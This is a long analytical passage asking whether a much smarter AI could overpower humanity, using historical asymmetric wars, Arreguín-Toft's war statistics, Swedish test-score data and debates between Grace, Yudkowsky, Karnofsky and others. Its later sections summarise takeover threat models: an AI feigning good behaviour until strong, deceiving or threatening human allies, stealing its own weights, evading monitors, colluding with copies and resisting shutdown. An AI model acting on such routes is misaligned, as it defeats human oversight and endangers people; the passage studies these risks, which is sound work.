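Narváez's deputy, Álvar Núñez Cabeza de Vaca, had argued against leaving the ships. Narváez expected to meet them at a large harbour to the north, but there was no such harbour, and his party and the ships never found each other.

In Apalachee, in northern Florida, Narváez tried what worked for Cortés and later for Pizarro, seizing a settlement and taking its chief hostage. But the settlement was a village of forty houses and its chief ruled no empire, so the Apalachee kept attacking. Their archers could shoot five or six times while a Spaniard loaded his crossbow, then disappear into the woods. They also attacked the Spaniards chest-deep in a swamp, where horses were useless and armour was a burden. Narváez had earlier received maize from a chief who was an enemy of the Apalachee, but they formed no alliance like the one between Cortés and Tlaxcala.

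Only 242 men reached the coast, according to *The Conquest of Tenochtitlàn*, a college text from CNM. They ate their horses, built five boats and set out for Mexico, but storms, thirst and hunger killed most of them. Four of the men who had marched inland reached Mexico City in 1536.

The Mapuche of southern Chile held out against Spain for much longer. Pedro de Valdivia, who had served under Pizarro, founded Santiago in 1541 and then built forts and towns south of the Biobío river. In December 1553 several thousand Mapuche killed him and his escort of about 50 Spaniards at Tucapel. Their leader, Lautaro, had worked for Valdivia as a groom and knew how Spanish cavalry fought. He sent in fresh groups of warriors one after another so the horsemen could not rest.

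In 1598 a few hundred Mapuche, by now on horseback, killed another governor and about 50 Spaniards at Curalaba. Spain lost its towns south of the Biobío River over the next few years, and in 1641 it accepted the river as a frontier. The Mapuche stayed independent until Chile's army occupied their land in the second half of the 19th century.

Like the Incas, the Mapuche suffered epidemics and faced Spanish steel and horses. But they had no emperor or capital and lived in many independent communities, so a captured leader couldn't order the rest to stop fighting. They also had decades to copy Spanish methods, time the Incas mostly lacked.

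In 1513 Albuquerque attacked the walled port of Aden with about 1,000 Portuguese and 400 Indian soldiers. The attack failed because too many men climbed the scaling ladders at once and the ladders broke, stranding those who had already got over the wall. He withdrew after half a day. He had taken Goa and Melaka with forces of roughly this size, so Aden shows how much the result could vary when the attacker's skill stayed the same.

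### A count of unequal wars

The best-known systematic count comes from the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, went through a standard database of wars since 1800 and picked out those between very unequal sides. He measured a side's strength by multiplying its population $P$ by the size of its armed forces $F$. A war between a stronger side A and a weaker side B counts as unequal if

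$$\frac{P_A F_A}{2} \ge 5\,P_B F_B.$$

He halved A's strength because powerful states usually have commitments elsewhere. In 1965, for example, the United States had 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, and North Vietnam had 19 million people and 256,000 troops. With its strength halved, the United States had an advantage of about 50 to 1.

Multiplying the two numbers makes the sides look more unequal than they might seem to a general. A side with 3.2 times the population and 3.2 times as many soldiers meets the threshold. Many of these wars were far more lopsided, but the definition also includes wars with much smaller disparities than the one Cortés faced.

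The article lists 197 wars. Arreguín-Toft's later book, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, has 200, of which the weaker side won 28.5%. Its share rose in every half-century:

| Period | Wars | Won by the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 51.2% |

"Won" is generous, because the article counts stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side. The Korean War is one of them.

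### Why stronger sides lose

In 1975 Andrew Mack argued that stronger sides lose because they have less at stake. The weaker side is fighting for survival, while the stronger side can lose and carry on much as before. If the war drags on, its voters or rival politicians eventually force it to give up. Mack applied this to Vietnam, and it fits well. According to Arreguín-Toft, American forces had defeated North Vietnam militarily by 1969, but its leaders expected American public opinion to turn against the war and were prepared to wait, whatever their losses. The US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had concluded in 1967 that bombing the North until it gave in would amount to virtual genocide.

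Arreguín-Toft objects that powerful states often believe their stakes are high. Britain fought two small Boer republics in 1899 because it thought losing the Cape would endanger the route to India, and with it the empire. Mack's theory also can't explain why weaker sides have been winning more often, since the wars in every period were about equally lopsided by this measure.

Arreguín-Toft himself explains these defeats by strategy. A direct approach aims to destroy the enemy's forces, and an indirect one aims to destroy the enemy's will to fight. For a weaker side, the indirect approach is guerrilla warfare. For a stronger side, it is what he calls barbarism, which means systematically attacking civilians or otherwise breaking the laws of war. He expects the stronger side to win if both choose the same approach, because nothing offsets its greater strength. If the approaches differ, the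 weaker side can avoid the stronger side's attacks and wait. In his opening example, from 1974, Muhammad Ali lay against the ropes while George Foreman wore himself out punching, then knocked Foreman out in the eighth round.

The results fit this pattern. The stronger side won 76% of the wars when the two sides' approaches matched, and the weaker side won 63% when they didn't. Mismatched wars also lasted longer, averaging 4.9 years compared with 2.7 years for matched ones.

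But strategy explains very little of the trend. The share of mismatched wars rose from 5.9% in the first half-century to 22.2% in the last. If $s$ is that share, and the weaker side always won 24% of matched wars and 63% of mismatched ones, its overall share of victories would be

$$0.24(1-s) + 0.63s,$$

which rises only from 26% to 33%. The actual rise was from 12% to 51%. Something must also have changed within the matched wars. On the article's list, the weaker side won two of the 30 matched wars before 1850 and 12 of the 30 from 1950 onward.

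MacDonald thinks the change was political (*Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, 2013). In the 19th century, colonial powers had public support, local collaborators, little interference from other great powers, and the freedom to choose their battles. In the 20th century they faced indifferent publics and hostile superpowers, and collaborators were harder to find. According to a summary by START, a research centre at the University of Maryland, his statistical analysis found that colonial governments were significantly more likely to lose to insurgents after 1918.

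In *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson instead blame mechanisation. They argue that as armies mechanised after the First World War, they learned less from local people. A 19th-century army depended on the people around it for much of what it needed, while soldiers in armoured vehicles have less reason to talk to them. If Lyall and Wilson are right, extra resources can make an army worse at finding its enemy.

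### How far to trust the count

Arreguín-Toft admits that records of many colonial and civil wars give neither troop numbers nor strategies. The strategies he did record are open to dispute. He describes American intervention in Vietnam, his main example, as a mismatch, but codes the Vietnam War as a match in his list of cases. He also codes the Algerian war of independence and the Soviet war in Afghanistan, two famous guerrilla wars, as matches. Only 22 wars on the list are mismatches, so recoding a few could noticeably change the 63%. Sides also choose strategies to suit their terrain and weapons, and terrain and weapons may affect the outcome directly.

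Which side counts as the winner also depends on when the war is judged. The book's total of 200 includes the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, which had recently begun, and its percentages can be reproduced only by counting both as victories for the stronger side. But the Taliban returned to power in Afghanistan in 2021. The article counts Russia's war in Chechnya as a defeat because Russia withdrew in 1996, but Russia invaded again in 1999 and regained control.

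Measuring strength by population and troop numbers leaves out weapons and training. By that measure, Japan counts as the weaker side when it beat Russia in 1904–05, and so does Israel in the Six-Day War of 1967. But both had well-trained, modern forces, and hardly any observers at the time thought they were weak in every sense.

Arreguín-Toft's count of 197 wars is a poor test of whether a small force can conquer a large society. It excludes wars in which the two sides' forces became much more equal during the war, as they did when Cortés gathered tens of thousands of allies. The stronger side also started most of the wars it includes. Another scholar, T. V. Paul, lists twenty wars that the weaker side started between 394 BC and 1993, and only eleven of them are in Arreguín-Toft's count.

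Lyall has since built another dataset, Project Mars. In EGAP's *Q&A with Members*, an interview for a network of governance researchers, he says he was frustrated with existing data that favoured Western countries and their wars. He and 134 research associates collected evidence in 21 languages. The dataset covers 229 belligerents in 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011, according to Our World in Data (2026).

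Project Mars can't correct the 28.5% figure, though. The dataset covers wars with at least 500 battle deaths in which the sides fought each other directly, and leaves out guerrilla warfare, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). Lyall uses it to argue that armies fight worse when their state discriminates against some of the ethnic groups they recruit from, because soldiers from those groups are less willing to fight and units trust one another less. A count of soldiers can therefore overstate a side's strength, just as a count of the Aztecs' subjects would have included many people who wanted the Aztecs to lose.

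### Whether the smarter side lost

The claim is that skill brings victory, so a defeat counts against it only if the more skilful side lost. The table sorts some of these campaigns by resources (mainly people and soldiers) and strategy. The judgements about strategy are rough, and hindsight affects them because people tend to admire whatever the winner did.

| Campaign | More resources | Better strategy | Winner |
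|---|---|---|---|
| Aden, 1513 | Aden, with its walls and population | Neither, clearly | Aden |
| Florida, 1528 | The Apalachee | The Apalachee | The Apalachee |
| Southern Chile, 1553–1641 | Spain as a whole, but not its forces in Chile | The Mapuche | The Mapuche |
| The Caucasus, 1830–59 | Russia | The Murids at first, Russia later | Russia |
| South Africa, 1899–1902 | Britain | The Boers, for much of the war | Britain |
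| Russia and Japan, 1904–05 | Russia | Japan | Japan |
| Vietnam, 1965–75 | The United States | North Vietnam | North Vietnam |

Chile, Japan and Vietnam support the claim to some extent, because the side with the better strategy beat an opponent with more people, soldiers or money. They also weaken the view that humanity would be safe simply because it has more people and resources. The failures of Narváez and Albuquerque are weak evidence against the claim, since neither man clearly outthought his opponents, but they are evidence against the idea that Spanish or Portuguese experience and equipment were enough by themselves.

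The wars in the Caucasus and South Africa are more of a problem for the claim. The Murids, Muslim mountain peoples who resisted Russian rule, raided Russian forts and retreated into the beech forests of Chechnya. Russia eventually cut down the forests and bombarded the mountain strongholds with heavy artillery. The Boers turned to guerrilla warfare after the British captured the first of their capitals, partly because they trusted the British to spare civilians. Britain won the war after putting Boer families in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died.

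In both wars, the side with more resources could keep trying after failures until it found something that worked. Humanity might have the same advantage over an AI, if its early failures left it able to try again.

But these contests were all between humans, and the difference in skill was small compared with the one the claim supposes. We can therefore learn little from the Boers' defeat about an opponent that could have anticipated the camps. For the same reason, we can't treat North Vietnam's victory as a small version of a superintelligence's. It may have owed as much to a willingness to accept enormous losses as to good planning.

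The winners' aims were also limited. North Vietnam wanted the Americans to leave, and the Mapuche wanted to keep Spain north of a river. Neither tried to rule the country that had sent the army. An AI that wanted only to keep running might succeed in a similar way, by making a shutdown do more harm than people would accept. An AI that wanted to take over would need to do much more, and victories like North Vietnam's give little reason to think it would succeed.

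The losing powers could also go home. Americans went on living much as before after Vietnam, but people facing a takeover would have nowhere to retreat to. By Mack's reasoning, they should fight harder and longer than a great power in a distant war, if they understood what was at stake.

If an AI gained the upper hand, people might hope to resist as guerrillas. Arreguín-Toft writes that guerrillas need somewhere to hide and a population that supports them. He adds that they also depend on the enemy's restraint, because they leave their homes and families within its reach. An AI that didn't care whether people lived would have no such restraint, and he expects guerrillas to lose to an enemy without it.

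## Intelligence and power among people, organisations and species

We can only guess how much of Lautaro's or the Boer commanders' success came from intelligence, because they never took an intelligence test. But armies and psychologists have tested millions of people, and we can see which of them ended up with money or high office. Grace thinks this evidence counts against the claim, because the biggest differences in power don't seem to come from intelligence. In her 2022 list of counterarguments, she reports that someone with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of people, can expect to earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ. She also points out that Mensa, the society for people with very high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world", and that elected representatives are only slightly smarter than average.

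Mensa is a weak example because it is mostly a social club and isn't trying to run anything. The income figures are better evidence, but income is a poor measure of power, and many clever people prefer an interesting job to a well-paid one. Grace also suggests that people who get rich or famous through their minds often do it by impressing an audience, as writers and comedians do, and that scientists and engineers get rich or famous less often. That may be true of fame. But several of the world's richest people studied engineering or computer science, although they got rich by owning companies.

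Grace uses two imaginary people, Charlotte and David, to distinguish two ideas. The first is that if Charlotte has more power than David, she will tend to gain even more. The second is that if Charlotte is smarter, she will gain on David even though he has more power. The claim that a much smarter agent would get what it wants depends on the second idea, because humanity would start with nearly all the resources. Grace knows of no theoretical reason to believe the second idea. The odds games give some reason to believe it in chess, but only when the handicap isn't too large.

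She also observes that elephants don't rule gnats. Elephants have no reason to want to, so the example is little evidence about a contest between opponents. Rats are a better test, because people have tried to get rid of them for thousands of years. Rats breed fast, hide well and eat what people leave lying around, and they are still in every big city. So a much less intelligent opponent can survive a long campaign against it. But rats don't decide how people run those cities. If humanity survived an AI the way rats have survived us, the AI would still have taken over.

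### The Swedish test scores

Sweden has unusually good data on intelligence and political office because its army used to test nearly all young men. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) linked the scores of men born between 1951 and 1980 to national records of who ran for office, who won and what everybody did for a living. About 90% of men born in those years went through enlistment, usually at 18.

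The men took a written test of problem solving and of numerical, verbal, spatial and technical ability, which the army scored from 1 to 9. They had reason to try hard because better results led to better postings. A psychologist also interviewed each man who scored at least 5 and rated his leadership potential on the same scale, looking for traits such as perseverance, independence and emotional stability.

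The table gives average test scores for several occupations in 2011. The third column converts the scores into standard deviations, an idea from Barak and Edelman. This shows how far a score is from the average compared with how much scores usually vary.

| Group | Average test score | Standard deviations above the average man | Average leadership score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All men tested | 5.1 | 0 | 5.3 |
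| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 6.1 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 6.4 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 6.5 |

On the usual IQ scale, the average member of parliament would score about 110 and the average doctor about 118. The chief executives of large companies had lower test scores than the doctors but earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman take this as a sign that intelligence matters less in jobs that require long-term decisions about many people. They add that societies and firms don't choose their most intelligent members as leaders, and that leaders who succeed in one place often fail in another that seems similar.

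Dal Bó and colleagues were more impressed by how well the politicians did. Some economic theories predict that able people will stay out of politics because they can earn more elsewhere. In Sweden, the average score rose with rank, from 5.5 for unsuccessful candidates for local councils to 5.9 for councillors, 6.2 for mayors and 6.4 for members of parliament. Elected politicians also outscored their brothers, and this gap was 70% as large as their lead over the population, so coming from a good family explains only a small part of that lead.

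A modest difference between averages can also conceal a large difference in people's chances. Suppose that the scores of members of parliament and of all men follow normal curves of the same width, with the first curve $\mu$ standard deviations further up. Then a man who scores $z$ standard deviations above average is

$$e^{\mu z}$$

times as likely to be in parliament as a man with an average score. For $\mu = 0.7$ and $z = 2$, that is about four times as likely. The same calculation for doctors gives eleven times.

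Four times is a lot, but Sweden has about seven million adults and only 349 seats in parliament, so almost none of the cleverest men get one. In business, too, Science Norway's *The people who become CEOs aren't necessarily the smartest in the company* reports that for each person who becomes the head of a large company, often more than a hundred people below them score higher on the qualities we associate with managers. Intelligence improves a person's chances of gaining power, but other factors determine which of the many intelligent people get it.

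One of those things is which career people want. A young man with excellent scores may become a doctor because he would rather treat patients than sit on committees, and the data can't show how he would have done in politics. Medical schools also select students by their grades, while voters don't choose politicians that way.

The written test also measures only part of the skill the claim concerns. Politicians and executives have to judge people, persuade them and keep going when things go wrong. On the leadership score, which comes closer to measuring these abilities, the heads of large companies score higher than the doctors, and economists do badly. A superintelligence would have the politician's abilities as well as the economist's. The Swedish scores are therefore good evidence against the narrower idea that an AI could gain power just by being brilliant at exam problems.

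Finally, Swedish law limits what any officeholder can do. A member of parliament has one vote in 349, however clever they are. The study shows who gets positions under those rules, but not how much power an exceptionally skilled person could take by ignoring them.

### Human dominance and shared knowledge

Grace thinks humans are powerful mainly because they share their small discoveries and accumulate them over generations. In her view, intelligence helped, but people who make the popular comparison with chimpanzees are wrong to credit it with our rise to dominance.

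She asks readers to compare Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an ordinary American of today. Fetching water could take Alice a whole day of hard work. Bob can order drinks from across the ocean, along with furniture, electronics and information. His power comes from the use of intelligence, but most of that intelligence belonged to other people, many of them dead. He also benefits from banks, the internet and other means of coordinating with millions of strangers, whereas Alice's best hope might be an occasional meeting of several tribes.

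Barak and Edelman make the same argument about Archimedes and Newton. Newton need not have been smarter to achieve more, because he was born later and had more earlier work to build on. They estimate that the scientific revolution eventually increased the world's economic output about 10,000-fold, although people's brains were no better than those of their hunter-gatherer ancestors.

Accumulated knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees couldn't use ours even if they had access to it. A species needs a good deal of intelligence, and probably language, before it can accumulate knowledge at all. The two sides disagree about what more intelligence would add after that point. Barak and Edelman compare the human case to computers. A very simple machine can do only certain calculations, but past a certain threshold, a machine can do any calculation that any other computer can,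 given enough memory and time. Beyond that threshold, the limit is the resources of the whole system rather than the sophistication of each part. They think humans passed a similar threshold when they developed language, and that individual intelligence has not been the bottleneck since.

People who believe the claim expect what Barak and Edelman call a "second phase transition", after which AI would be as far above humans as humans are above other animals. The history of our species doesn't rule that out, but such a transition has happened only once, and we can't infer from one case whether there is another threshold further up.

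### One AI or millions of copies

The two explanations of human power lead to different predictions about AI, assuming that the AI has access to what humans have written down:

| What made humans powerful | One very capable AI | Millions of copies that share what they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Each individual's intelligence | It could overpower humanity alone, if it were as far above us as we are above chimpanzees | They would win sooner, but one might have been enough |
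| Shared knowledge and cooperation | It would have about as much power as one brilliant person with the same rights and contacts | They would be like a new society, which could rival or overtake ours |

Grace illustrates the bottom left of the table with the Manhattan Project, in which about 100,000 people worked for several years to build the atomic bomb. John von Neumann, one of the most gifted scientists of the century, joined them, but this "did not reduce it to an afternoon". If an AI is somewhat smarter than a person, we shouldn't expect it to design and build better weapons than a whole society can. She thinks people who expect this are comparing the AI with one human when they should compare it with 100,000. Similarly, a person twice as smart as everybody else doesn't get technology twice as good, but can just buy a larger share of the technology everybody else uses.

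The same reasoning makes having many copies of an AI much more worrying. Suppose a million copies each spend one day learning something different, then pool the results. Each copy then has a million days of experience, or about 2,700 years. People can't do this, because they have to teach one another slowly and each new person starts from nothing. The calculation assumes that the copies can combine what they learn without losing any of it, which may be hard. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating. She therefore concludes that AI systems are at least as likely to outperform us under her explanation of human power as under the usual one.

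So Grace thinks the total amount of thinking matters more than how clever any one system is. She writes that AI systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. They would also have to use that capacity for their own purposes, not just for the work people gave them.

On some tasks, people's abilities don't add up in this way. Grace imagines grading mathematical problems by difficulty. If several people can solve problems at level 9 and nobody can solve one at level 10, humanity as a whole can't solve one either. The first AI to solve a level 10 problem would be only a little better than the best mathematician, but it would already surpass all of humanity at that task.

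Numbers help little here because a group's best idea improves slowly as the group grows. Suppose the quality of people's ideas follows a normal curve and a group always recognises its best idea. The best idea from 100 people will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best from a million people about 4.9. The second group is 10,000 times larger, but its best idea is less than twice as far above the mean. Copies of one AI would gain even less, since their ideas would be more alike. They would also share the same weaknesses, so a trick that worked on one copy, like the ring attack on KataGo, might work on all of them.

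A takeover would involve both kinds of task. Copies of an AI can divide up the work of breaking into thousands of computers. Choosing a strategy is more like solving the level 10 problem, so an AI no better at strategy than the best humans would gain much less from having a million copies think about it.

### What about corporations?

Corporations already combine the work of many minds, and they haven't taken over the world. Grace tests the usual argument for AI catastrophe by replacing "AI systems" with "corporations". Corporations pursue goals and are far more capable than any individual. We don't know how to give them exactly the goals humanity would want, and one that pursued only revenue might do terrible harm once it was powerful enough. By the same reasoning, corporations should destroy humanity or gradually take control of the future. They do cause real problems, but few people expect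 anything like that, so Grace thinks the argument proves too much.

Corporations have not always been kept in check. The East India Company came to rule much of India, until the British government took over from it in 1858. But unlike corporations today, the company had its own army and was a long way from any court that could restrain it.

The fullest case against comparing corporations with superintelligences is in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article from an online encyclopedia that covered AI safety. It gives several reasons why a corporation is less dangerous than a superintelligence would be:

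- *Corporations consist of people.* Even the employees of a tobacco company might refuse to carry out a plan that killed them too. Employees also have their own interests. If a manager had a rival firm's chief executive murdered, the shareholders would get most of the benefit and the manager would go to prison.
- *They have rivals.* Each large company faces others of the same size, as well as governments, customers and suppliers. All of these consist of people who think just as fast and are just as clever.
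- *The law can punish the individuals who make the decisions*, and not just the company.
- *They are no better at strategy than their best people.* Boeing can design a far better airliner than any single engineer could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had entered a Go tournament in 2010, it could have done little more than send its strongest player. In 1999 Kasparov played a chess game against a team of people from all over the world, who voted on each move, and he won.
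- *They don't think faster than people*, whereas an AI might, and its copies might cooperate perfectly.

These differences are real, but Grace considers some of them herself and answers that if they stop corporations from being dangerous, the argument about AI has to mention them. She is right, and once they are mentioned, the claim applies only to an AI that is much smarter than people, whose copies stay loyal to one another, that has no rivals of similar strength, and that nobody can punish or restrain. Some AI systems might not meet all these conditions. For example, several companies might have systems of about the same ability and use them to watch one another. The differences in speed and strategy are harder to remove, because they come from the AI itself.

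A forum reply to Grace, *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, objects that corporations are the wrong organisations to look at. The governments of the United States and China are much more powerful, and they don't let companies own nuclear weapons. Governments have built enough of these weapons to cause an enormous disaster and have apparently come close to using them several times. Some have also seized great power and done terrible things with it, though none has ever ruled everybody. The post reasonably concludes that it is unclear whether this record supports or undermines the argument about AI. The record does suggest that companies have been relatively harmless partly because stronger governments restrained them.

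### How wide is the human range?

Defenders of the claim can accept nearly all of this evidence about people and still reply that a superintelligence would be far outside the human range. Money, friends or luck may easily make up for a small difference in ability but not for a huge one.

The Elo formula shows how this could be true. A chess player with a lead of 50 rating points has an expected score of 57%, while a player with a lead of 1,000 points has an expected score of 99.7%. Someone who had only watched games between players 50 points apart might conclude that skill hardly mattered, and that sleep or luck decided most games. If the smartest and least smart people are like two players 50 points apart, we can learn very little about a much smarter AI from studies of Swedish politicians.

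Yudkowsky has long argued that differences in intelligence between people are small compared with those between species. He draws a line with a mouse at one end, a chimpanzee some way along it, and then the village idiot and Einstein almost at the same point. He places those two so close together because human brains are nearly identical in design, and because evolution took far longer to get from a mouse to a chimpanzee than to produce the differences between people.

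Grace answers that the human range is already wide. In chess, she puts the best human players about 2,000 Elo points above the worst. The gap between an amateur and somebody who chooses moves at random is 400 to 2,800 points, according to guesses on a chess forum. So the human range might be several times as large as the range below it, or somewhat smaller, but it isn't tiny in either case.

The history of chess programs supports her view. According to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), from AI Impacts, the research project Grace helped to found, a program played like a human beginner, with a rating of about 800, in 1957, roughly when the first complete chess program appeared. Programs then took 49 years to pass the best human. By July 2020 the top program was rated 3,558, which was 676 points above Carlsen's record. The gap between a beginner and Carlsen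 is about three times as large. The page notes that the earliest ratings are unreliable, but Go shows a similar pattern. Programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner level to beyond the best humans, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). AI systems have improved faster at forecasting, where they closed a 20-point gap with professionals in about a year.

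Grace attributes the large differences in performance between nearly identical human brains to new harmful mutations in each generation, since it is easy to make a complicated machine much worse by breaking one small part. A car with a cut fuel line, for example, is almost identical to one that works. So we can't infer from the large differences between people how hard it would be to build something better than the best of them.

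In Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Scott Alexander tries to reconcile Yudkowsky's picture with Grace's data. He had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he saw how gradually the programs had improved. He considers whether humans could be so far beyond other animals that there is room for big differences between one human and another. On an imaginary scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200.

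No such scale exists, and the nearest thing to it, the encephalisation quotient, gives different answers depending on whether we compare ratios or differences. It compares an animal's brain with the size expected for its body, and is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is bigger than the step from chimpanzee to human as a ratio (five times against three), but smaller as a difference (2 against 5). Alexander also points out that a wide human range would be only partly reassuring. An AI might take a long time to cross it, but if evolution went so far beyond chimpanzees in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design works.

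Another weakness of Grace's chess figures is that most of the difference between a beginner and a champion comes from practice. A child who starts at 800 and becomes a grandmaster at 2,500 has crossed most of the human range with the same brain. So the figures show that people differ enormously in a skill they can learn, but not that they differ as much in the general ability that the Swedish army tested. When two chess players are that far apart, the better one wins almost every game. To extend her evidence about income and office to a superintelligence, Grace would need to show that people differ just as widely in the skills that bring power, and that the most skilled still often lose to opponents with more money or better connections. We can't check this because there is no equivalent of an Elo rating for political skill.

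## What an AI would start with and what present systems have done

An AI would start from a position unlike that of any chess player, conquistador or politician. Cortés could retreat to Tlaxcala after a disaster and wait for another ship, whereas an AI would need computers that belong to its opponents. But an AI would have two advantages that Cortés lacked. It could copy itself, and its opponents would ask it for help with their work. Chess and conquest are evidence about an AI only if it would face similar conditions, and many of the conditions would be different.

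| | Humanity | The AI |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and electricity | People own the data centres and power stations and can switch them off | It can't run without them, though it might rent or steal computers elsewhere |
| Weapons and law | Armies, police, courts and property rights | None of its own, unless people connect it to weapons or act for it |
| Numbers | More than eight billion people | As many copies as it can find computers for |
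| Speed | People may need weeks to agree on a response | It could think far faster, but experiments and deliveries would still take time |
| Knowledge | Spread among millions of specialists | One system has learned from much of what they have written |
| Access | People decide what an AI may connect to | More than a billion people already use AI, many of them at work |
| Other AI systems | People can ask them for advice and use them as guards | It might persuade them to cooperate with it |
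| Timing | People can act once they recognise the danger | It can behave well until it is strong |

Most of the human advantages help little if people don't know a contest has begun, because nobody presses an off switch without a reason. Pressing it also gets harder over time, since a firm that has replaced half its staff with AI can't return to its old methods as easily as one that has used AI for a month.

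The AI's advantages are uncertain too. Its copies might not cooperate, and thinking fast doesn't help much while it waits for a laboratory result. It can also have access to resources without controlling them, just as a bank clerk can reach the cash but the bank counts it every evening.

### Would humanity's head start be enough?

Yudkowsky and Soares think the head start would hardly matter. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of their book for Lawfare, Kraus (2025) reports that they compare the conflict to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. They expect a superintelligence to find strategies that no human can foresee, using science we don't yet have. They add that electronic switches are much faster than neurons, so a machine might think thousands of times faster than a person.

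The cavalry would lose because of the other side's weapons, so the comparison assumes the AI already has weapons far ahead of ours. Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons to think it could get them quickly. Their "best wild guess" is that a superintelligence would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life. It would learn what it could from existing data and simulations, allow for whatever it still didn't know, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories.

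Holden Karnofsky argued on Cold Takes in 2022 that AI systems wouldn't even have to be smarter than people. A company needs far more computing power to train a large model than to run one copy of it. If training takes $C$ operations and a copy needs $f$ operations per second, the same computers can run

$$N = \frac{C}{f \times 3.15\times 10^{7}}$$

copies for a year, since a year has about 31.5 million seconds. For example, if $C$ is $10^{30}$ and $f$ is $10^{14}$, then $N$ is about 320 million. Karnofsky's own estimate, which he based on a report by Ajeya Cotra, was several hundred million copies. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

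Karnofsky doubts that people could simply unplug hostile AI systems. He expects such systems to behave well at first, much as a rebellious population avoids hopeless attacks on its government until it sees a real chance. Meanwhile, they could recruit human allies through deception, threats or promises of good treatment later. The allies would rent property where the systems could run their own servers, and the authorities might see nothing wrong because the property would officially belong to people. If such a base had enough weapons or allies, governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

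This argument relies on resources instead of a skill gap, so it doesn't support the claim that a much smarter agent would win. It does describe how an AI could no longer have a handicap by the time any fighting started. Karnofsky assumes that the copies would coordinate against people. If they didn't, several hundred million capable workers would be an enormous resource for humanity. The same computers could belong in either column of the table, depending on whose goals the copies pursue.

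The journalist Timothy B. Lee accepts that AI may surpass human intelligence but doubts that it would then become powerful enough to kill everyone. In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, he calls this step the weakest link in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. He argues that a rogue AI would start with a "massive material disadvantage" against governments and companies that want to keep their power. His examples are Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing, who helped the Allies win the Second World War. They were cleverer than the politicians they worked for, but they needed a government to enrich uranium or intercept messages, and the politicians stayed in charge.

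Lee also uses one of Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments against them. They compare training an AI to evolution, whose results "you can't predict" in detail, however clever you are. Lee thinks an AI that tries to design organisms, win battles or influence elections must face the same limit, so it would have to experiment, and experiments are slow and often go wrong. This seems only partly right, because an agent can sometimes steer what it can't predict, as a person does when balancing a broom on a palm. But it has to correct mistakes before they grow, and slow experiments make that harder.

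Kraus looks at the book's story of Sable, a fictional AI that takes over the world. Sable gets past its safety controls and steals its own weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It then runs an unmonitored copy of itself, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. It improves itself into a true superintelligence only later. Kraus thinks people could stop Sable at each step. The developers could take warning signs seriously, companies and laboratories could improve their security, and cheap AI models could check everything the system writes for signs of hostility.

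Kraus also finds it implausible that nobody would suspect an AI of causing any of this. In the story, intelligence agencies attribute Sable's cyberattacks to human hackers, and a plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting that an AI started it. If a defender replies that Sable's route is only one example and that a superintelligence would choose a better one, the story gives us little reason to think that a better one exists. Kraus concludes that whether an AI would succeed against humanity remains an open question, and that it is far too early for sceptics to declare victory.

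### Advice from the second-best AI

A person can easily avoid losing badly to Stockfish by running another copy and playing the moves it recommends. Lee points out that this should give an even score. He expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly better than the smartest people, and rival companies to catch up within months. Humanity would then face the AI with advice from another system nearly as good.

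Under the Elo formula, a person who followed all the advice of an engine rated 100 points below the opponent's engine would have an expected score of 36%. If the adviser were 400 points weaker, the expected score would be 9%. An amateur without an adviser would score almost nothing. In a real conflict, people would also have nearly all the resources, like a player with an engine's advice and an extra rook.

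But the advice has to be honest. A copy of Stockfish will play equally well for either side, while a copy of an AI that had turned against people might have the same goals as the original. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we wouldn't know how to keep any of these systems on our side, so they might cooperate with one another. Kraus replies that controlling them may be easier than that, and that even imperfect control might prevent widespread collusion. Systems from different companies seem safer as advisers than copies of the suspected AI, though similar training could give them similar faults. People would also need to act on the advice quickly, which is hard while checking whether the adviser is lying.

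### Getting what it wants without a fight

An AI that wants more computers could earn money and rent them. The owner would gain too, and nobody would have a reason to resist. An agent can often get what it wants this way, because most people who have something it wants are willing to sell it. Such successes aren't evidence that a much smarter agent would prevail despite opposition, but a series of them could leave people unable to oppose the AI later.

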